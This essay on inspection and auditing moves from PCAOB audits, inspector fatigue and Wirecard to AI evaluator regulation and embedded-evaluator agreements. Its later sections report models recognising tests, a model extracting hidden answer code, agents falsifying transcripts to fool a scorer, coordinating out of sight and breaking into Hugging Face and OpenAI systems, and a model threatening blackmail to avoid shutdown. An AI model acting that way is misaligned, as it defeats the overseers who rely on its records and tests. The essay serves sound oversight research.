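
Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's and Switzerland's, refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, and the effect appeared whether or not a country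 had its own audit regulator.

However, governments did not grant access at random, and those that granted it may have been tightening other rules at the same time. The additional warnings might also reflect what Arruñada calls defensive auditing rather than better judgment. The reduced signs of manipulation are evidence against that explanation, but researchers usually infer manipulation from patterns in the accounts rather than observing it directly.

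DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, come closer to testing whether the extra warnings are deserved. Auditors of larger American companies must also judge the company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. They found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on them. It gave more of those opinions to companies whose accounts did contain misstatements, which suggests better detection rather than indiscriminate caution. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

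This result was not certain in advance, because remedies cost money and an auditor who gives an adverse opinion risks losing the client. DeFond and Lennox also note that inspectors did not report, for any deficiency in the sample, that the auditor had missed an existing weakness, so a firm could have dismissed the deficiencies as complaints about paperwork. Their result is still weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because a firm with an unusually bad year would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and the PCAOB was pressing the whole profession about internal controls at the time.

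Inspections also seem to improve audits that the inspectors have no authority to review. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied foreign companies that were outside American regulation but shared an auditor with companies subject to it. The foreign companies' financial reporting improved after the PCAOB inspected that auditor. This is evidence that audit firms change their general practice, as well as the files they expect inspectors to read.

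### The last inspection of the day

An inspector's findings can also depend on their schedule and on the last place they visited. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel (2020) studied about 12,000 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. With each further inspection in a day, inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations. If a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time, they cited about 5% fewer. They cited more if the previous place they had visited was bad.

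A kitchen can change between noon and five o'clock, so giving the same inspector the same evidence twice is a cleaner test of consistency. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) had 72 fingerprint examiners judge 25 pairs of prints again after about seven months. Examiners repeated 89% of their original match decisions. Most of the changed answers were to "inconclusive", which is less alarming than a reversal but could still decide a criminal case.

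An inspectorate can reduce the effects of fatigue by scheduling its riskiest visits first. Rotating inspectors helps keep them from getting too used to a place. Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee found that Florida restaurant inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Part of the difference came from some inspectors being stricter than others, and part from the new inspectors seeing the restaurant for the first time.

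Re-inspection, like the backchecks in Gujarat, can expose both carelessness and dishonesty if the second inspector comes soon enough and doesn't know the first result. Blind duplicates do the same for documents. A supervisor gives the same file to two inspectors, or to one inspector twice, without telling them.

The results need careful reading, because inspectors who rarely find anything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two AI evaluators each flag 10% of a model's transcripts as breaches. If they flagged them at random, they would still agree on 82% (both passing 81% and both flagging 1%). If they actually agree on 90%, the usual correction for chance, called Cohen's kappa, is

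(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The two reviewers have closed less than half of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would not prove them right, since both could make the same mistake. To check whether they are right, the supervisor needs files whose correct answer is already known, as in the proficiency tests for chemical laboratories.

### Wirecard

Several German bodies could have caught the failures in the audits of Wirecard, a payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held for it in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

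The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to keep there. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. An auditor is supposed to run this kind of check itself, because a client that has invented an account can also invent the paperwork. EY replied that it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud, which even a thorough audit may miss. That defence is fair for auditors in general but weak here, because asking the bank is an ordinary procedure. EY did refuse to approve the 2019 accounts after the Philippine banks disowned the documents it had received.

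The financial regulator, BaFin, responded to critical press reports in early 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. It also asked a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The panel gave most of the work to one person and had not finished when the company collapsed 16 months later.

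A separate agency, Apas, supervised the auditors. Its head lost his job after admitting that he had traded Wirecard shares in the spring of 2020, while Apas was looking into EY's work. Apas did not sanction EY until April 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

Something like a re-inspection finally exposed the problem. In October 2019, under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate the allegations. KPMG had a narrow question and no earlier opinions to defend. Six months later it reported that it could not verify most of the profits Wirecard attributed to its business partners, or the matching bank balances.

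Germany then gave BaFin the panel's work and ended the exceptions that had let an audit firm keep a listed client for more than ten years. Both changes are sensible, but ten years is still a long time. BaFin had trusted the company over its critics, the panel had too few people, and Apas was slow, so adding another body with the same weaknesses would not have helped much.

### Who may audit an AI company?

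Rules for AI auditors are only beginning to appear. California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a public register of them. Under the bill's 2025 text, anyone performing an AI audit required by state law must first enrol with a state agency and describe their qualifications. The agency publishes these details and collects reports of misconduct. The 2025 text also barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. A register makes bad auditors easier to trace, but asking auditors to describe their qualifications screens them much less strictly than a test would.

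As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California measure, would have had the state's attorney general license private certifiers after considering, among other things, their independence from the AI industry. Developers would have gained some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified system. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The threat of revocation would have had to be credible to stop certifiers from competing on leniency, as New York's exhaust-testing stations did.

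Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed timetable prevents a company from commissioning an audit only when it expects a good result. It also means the state will need enough competent auditors by 2028.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific about competence. It expects companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own staff. Evaluators can show their expertise through relevant research, a widely used test they designed, or three years' work in the field. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. But a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies less incentive to help increase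 their number.

The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under that law, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to developers, so a careless evaluator mainly risks its reputation.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialties, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would expire when its assumptions no longer held, for instance after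 a company changed its model. Financial auditors have less need of such a rule, because their opinion covers a year that has already ended.

### The danger of an official list

Accreditation can protect the firms that get it first from competition. In 1975 the SEC began recognising certain credit-rating agencies, whose ratings then counted for regulatory purposes. By early 2003 it recognised only four. Congress made entry easier in 2006, and there are now about ten, but the three largest still issue well over 90% of ratings. In AI, a costly accreditation process could favour big consulting companies over small research groups that may be better at finding dangerous behaviour.

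An official standard can also be too weak. If the rules require ten familiar tests, an auditor that runs them has met its obligations, and the AI company has little reason to pay for an eleventh. Developers are likely to have a large say in which tests are required, because they know the most about their own systems.

Supporters can reply that AI companies already decide who is good enough to evaluate them, and that this also favors established evaluators. Specialist endorsements would let a group of ten people qualify to test for deception without auditing a whole company. The accrediting body could also judge applicants by how many planted faults they find, in an exercise like the one Anthropic's researchers ran in 2025. Small groups could beat large ones on such a test, and hiring compliance staff would be less help in passing it.

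That addresses the worry about entrenchment better than the one about weak standards. Even strict accreditation standards do not guarantee good work. The PCAOB lists BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, among those it inspected in 2023. In May 2024 the SEC shut the firm down, alleging that it had systematically ignored auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings.

Government approval of the standards helps only while the government wants them to be strict. The PCAOB's budget, leadership and rules all changed within about 18 months without a new law from Congress. A similar body for AI would be safer with funding set by formula and members whom the government could dismiss only for cause. It should also have to publish how many findings it removes between the draft and final versions of each report.

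## Can an inspector trust evidence produced by the AI it inspects?

Even a well-supervised AI evaluator depends on evidence from the model being examined. Evaluators watch the model in a test and read a record of its actions and reasoning. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The model may also falsify the record.

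For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. The American test for nitrogen oxides ran a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that looked for signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The car ran its pollution controls fully in the laboratory and cut them back on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions without knowing about the software. In 2013 they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens'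 results. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models.

A language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas someone had to write the software that Volkswagen used to detect emissions tests. The model can also draw on more cues than the movement of a steering wheel, and a suspiciously tidy set of files might be enough for it to recognize a test.

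### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and four colleagues measured it by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asking which came from tests rather than real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers and 50% for guessing. The models were asked directly, so the experiment could not show whether they think about this unprompted or act on the answer.

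Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction, and tested them in more than 180 settings. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. When the researchers varied that awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested than if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

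Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure 5%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the evaluator will measure about 1.1% and may report that misbehaviour has fallen by nearly four-fifths, although the rate in real tasks is still 5%.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In February 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, after an early version mentioned tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Counting written remarks gives only a minimum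 for how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without saying so. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

A contrived test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers kept closing off harmless options until the harmful one was the best one left. He defended this as a way to show people what the risk looks like. The experiment is decent evidence of what a model can do when it has no better option, but very poor evidence of how often it would do so. A model that takes the scene for fiction may also just be acting out a harmful character.

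The UK's AI Security Institute complained in July 2025 that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. A good control would run the same scene without the threat of a shutdown, to see whether the model still sends the email. The institute compared the tests to 1970s research that credited chimpanzees with sign language. Some researchers replied that the criticism did not apply to all the work, and the institute agreed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from these results about how models behave outside the test. He still sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a longer-term goal.

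### Three scores for one model

A model that knows it is in a test may also try to exploit the test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

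| How METR counts an attempt to cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see how the rule can matter so much, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success drops to 50%, so the choice of rule determines whether these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon.

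None of the rules for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is plainly right. Counting such an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming it did not do, although finding a hidden answer takes skills relevant to hacking risk. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

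According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR had little data on tasks that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so Sol ranked either below it or far above it.

METR was right to publish all three figures and call none of them robust, because publishing only one would have let the choice of rule determine the result. Even so, METR judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. Because its own measurement had failed, it had to base that judgment partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under inspection.

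METR also took some comfort from the cheating. It reasoned that a company able to spot this misconduct would probably spot worse, and warned that it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to evade detection. These views are consistent, because visible misconduct shows both that the model misbehaves and that the monitoring can catch it. But catching obvious cheating is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch subtle cheating, and an evaluator cannot use a count of incidents to tell an honest model from one that hides its misconduct well. For that, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of how much the monitoring misses, and METR said that checking this would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

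### Six days at OpenAI

A month later, METR had to reconstruct an incident from records that AI agents had been trying to falsify. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not realise it for a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company then gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

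Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their evidence and its faults in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days on site but found gaps in the data and returned twice at OpenAI's invitation, spending six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the three could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

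OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their two main sources were an archive of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attackers but could not show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Cotra said the team understood the agents' complicated organisation only on its final day there.

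To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that their collection covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

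Checking one record against another is good practice, but both records came from OpenAI. The company also copied the message archive on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the archive but could not rule it out.

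In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made the record show one command while it ran another. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks honestly. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Their automated search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

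Wijk and colleagues doubt that they missed anything much more ambitious, because they would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts. This is reasonable for the days they studied, but less reassuring about the following week, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

Oddly, the agents apparently did not try to alter the record of their reasoning, in which they openly discussed the falsification. That record was the investigators' best evidence of motive. OpenAI tries not to train its models on such reasoning, because penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to stop writing them down. Evaluators have a strong interest in companies maintaining this practice.

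### A participant reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would together have finished about four transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of Sol. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, too much for the team to check closely. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

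Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk called it "very credulous". In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review that analysis, suggested that it might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

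Besides this sort of bias, Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Sol lied to them or deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. The passages of reasoning that the investigators read and quoted therefore deserve more trust than percentages based on Sol's sorting of thousands of messages.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the case as a test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and thought the result counted against it. That judgment is too harsh on AI in general, because the team could not have investigated in the time it had without AI. But a model closely related to the one under investigation, working to a deadline, was about the worst choice of assistant.

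### What the terms left out

In late July, before the investigation began, METR listed what a proper investigation would need. The Decoder summarises the list in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's terms fell well short of those requirements.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
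| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to the article carried by The Indian Express. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure matters more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to better support future investigations.

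OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The report also marks where it paraphrases an agent's reasoning instead of quoting it. The statement about redactions helps, but it cannot cover evidence that the investigators never saw. They stand by their conclusions, but they changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and they acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

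The critics are right that nobody could have found the root cause on these terms, or judged whether OpenAI's repairs would work. But the investigators still corrected the public account. Early reports, including The Decoder's, said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

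The investigators also reported that the agents' instructions clearly restricted them to one intended method. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI had told the agents to win by any means. But Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, and METR had warned in June that the wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats.

### Evidence from outside the model's reach

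Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the date it gives for cutting off the agents, 13 July, matches the transcripts. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that engineers at a startup called Parse later found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI said this was consistent with what it was already investigating. Records like these can confirm what agents did to the outside world, but not why they did it.

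A company could keep a similar record of its own tests. A separate system would log every command and connection as it happened, in storage that neither the model nor the staff running the test could alter. An evaluator could compare this log with the transcript, and any mismatch would expose a false entry. The log would still miss activity on routes it did not cover, and agents in the July incident found several ways to communicate that nobody had planned for.

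Observing a model in ordinary use is the nearest equivalent to testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers had acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had hidden what they did. An evaluator can compare how often a model misbehaves in real work and in tests that resemble it. A large gap would suggest that the model detects the tests. If the model treats every task as a possible test and behaves well throughout, the outcome is good for as long as that behaviour continues.

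But a car pollutes every time somebody drives it, while a model may work for months without a chance to do serious harm, so evaluators will still need tests for rare and dangerous situations. They can make these tests harder for the model to recognise by starting from records of real tasks and changing only the detail under study.

Using analysis models from several makers would guard against a model that is lenient toward others from its own maker. If each model misses 30% of breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, two will both miss 9% and three will all miss 2.7%. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may be related. Suppose all the models miss the same 20% of breaches, and their other mistakes are unrelated. Adding a second model then reduces the share missed from 30% to about 21%, and a third barely helps. False alarms also add up.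 If each model wrongly flags 5% of innocent transcripts, three models together will flag about 14%.

People therefore still have to read some of the evidence, including a random sample of what the AI has passed as clean. At 50 hours per million tokens, one person would need about a year and a half to re-read 60 transcripts of a million tokens each, so most of the sample has to be short passages. A short passage can show that the AI misdescribed an action, but it may not reveal a plan that unfolds over several days or is divided among many agents, so the evaluator should also read a few transcripts in full. The evaluator should choose what to re-read only after the AI has submitted its analysis, so that the AI cannot know which of its claims somebody will check.

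## What do AI companies' agreements with outside evaluators allow?

An evaluator can re-read a random sample of transcripts only if its agreement with the company gives it the transcripts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work in their offices, but on very different terms.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model.

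### From reading reports to having a desk

METR's work inside Anthropic grew out of reviewing the company's documents. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe, and asked METR to check the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, sample test data and a critique by its own internal team. METR sent back a checklist of the assumptions it expected its judgment to rest on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR was allowed to publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

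An early version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Helping a company improve its report is a good use of a reviewer, but a reader who saw only the final review would think Anthropic's first version was stronger than it was. METR disclosed the earlier count in a footnote. In 2026 it improved on this by publishing one review of Anthropic's report as first received and another that accounted for planned changes.

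METR then took a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. All four companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it.

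METR made two large concessions. A company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of any of its non-public information. And METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

When companies drop out of an evaluation unannounced, the published results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and two have serious problems. If each of those two has a 50% chance of dropping out and the other eight stay, the published group will on average have nine companies, one of them with serious problems. A reader of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

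METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Dropping a claim that can't be defended is ordinary good practice. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because readers can't see what METR let the companies redact.

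### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and offered embedded evaluators as the first step. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

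At the end of the month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but, according to Reuters' report in The Indian Express, does not specify how to carry out the evaluations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so each company was left to negotiate the details with the evaluators it had chosen.

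Those negotiations went badly at first. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

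Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

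OpenAI's denial covers less than it seems to. Reuters had seen a contract of a kind AI companies already use. Such contracts can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If almost everything an evaluator learns on site is confidential, the right to withhold consent is almost a right to approve the report.

The worry about leaks does have some basis, though. METR's *Updates* page discloses two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and later probed the organisation's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A rule against evaluators working at two companies at once would reduce the danger, but separate teams of six at four companies would need 24 people, and evaluators with the right skills are already hard to hire.

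### The terms side by side

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal tools. Binding agreements bar them from sharing what they learn with METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, according to the French technology site Clubic.

METR's agreement is the highest of three tiers. The lowest tier is for narrow investigations. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators can move up after showing that they are competent and can keep secrets.

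OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| Agreement | Duration | Systems and records | Staff the evaluator may interview | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Unclear | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | METR |
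| Anthropic's middle tier | Unclear | More than the lowest tier, less than an employee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Unclear | What Anthropic chooses to share | Unclear | Limited to a narrow investigation |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant code, data and reasoning | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Four agreed claims |
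| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR, within that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many past transcripts | Those OpenAI has approved | An agreed topic, the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Model internals during training | Unclear | An agreed topic, monitoring and debugging training runs |

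A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. An evaluator who can query several checkpoints may be able to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

The rules on publication and payment differ too.

| Agreement | What the company can keep out of the report | Can the evaluator describe the redactions? | Payment to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, and say whether they were justified | None |
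| Anthropic's middle tier | The same | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Yes, and explain the effect on its conclusions | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | Confidential information, under OpenAI's usual practice | Yes, if they are major | None |
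| OpenAI and Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The right to describe redactions can make reports without a warning much more reliable. Suppose companies remove something important from one report in five. If evaluators may not mention the removal, any report has a 20% chance of missing something important. If they may mention it, and do so nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2.4% for a report without a warning. A reader who sees a warning knows that something is missing, but still has to take the evaluator's word for what the missing evidence supports.

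Anthropic's agreement gives METR unusually strong publication rights. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot veto publication" and that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. The exclusion of model architecture is still a gap, although Anthropic says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

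### Narrow questions at OpenAI

Apollo's four claims show how limits on access affect what an evaluator can conclude. The claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement, are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model were reasoning about subversion, somebody could detect that reasoning.

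The claim about internal use is a claim of completeness, like a state's assurance that it has no undeclared plutonium. To support it, Apollo would need records of all the models used inside OpenAI over the whole period. But UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set evaluation periods, so at best Apollo could conclude that it found no attempts by those models in those periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should at least stop readers from mistaking this narrow conclusion for the broader claim.

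Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. The public may therefore learn how well OpenAI's alignment tests work on released models but nothing about unreleased ones, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. Transluce describes the six weeks as a first step and intends to make a fuller assessment in early 2027. It will also publish what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Every evaluator should do this, because a list of refused requests is much more useful than a general statement that access was limited.

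METR has more freedom, at least on paper. It will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can choose its own searches and experiments within that run. A second assessment, agreed only provisionally, would test OpenAI's monitoring. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

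Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI hardly resembles an inspection. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire shouldn't count as a fourth independent check.

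### "Employee-like access"

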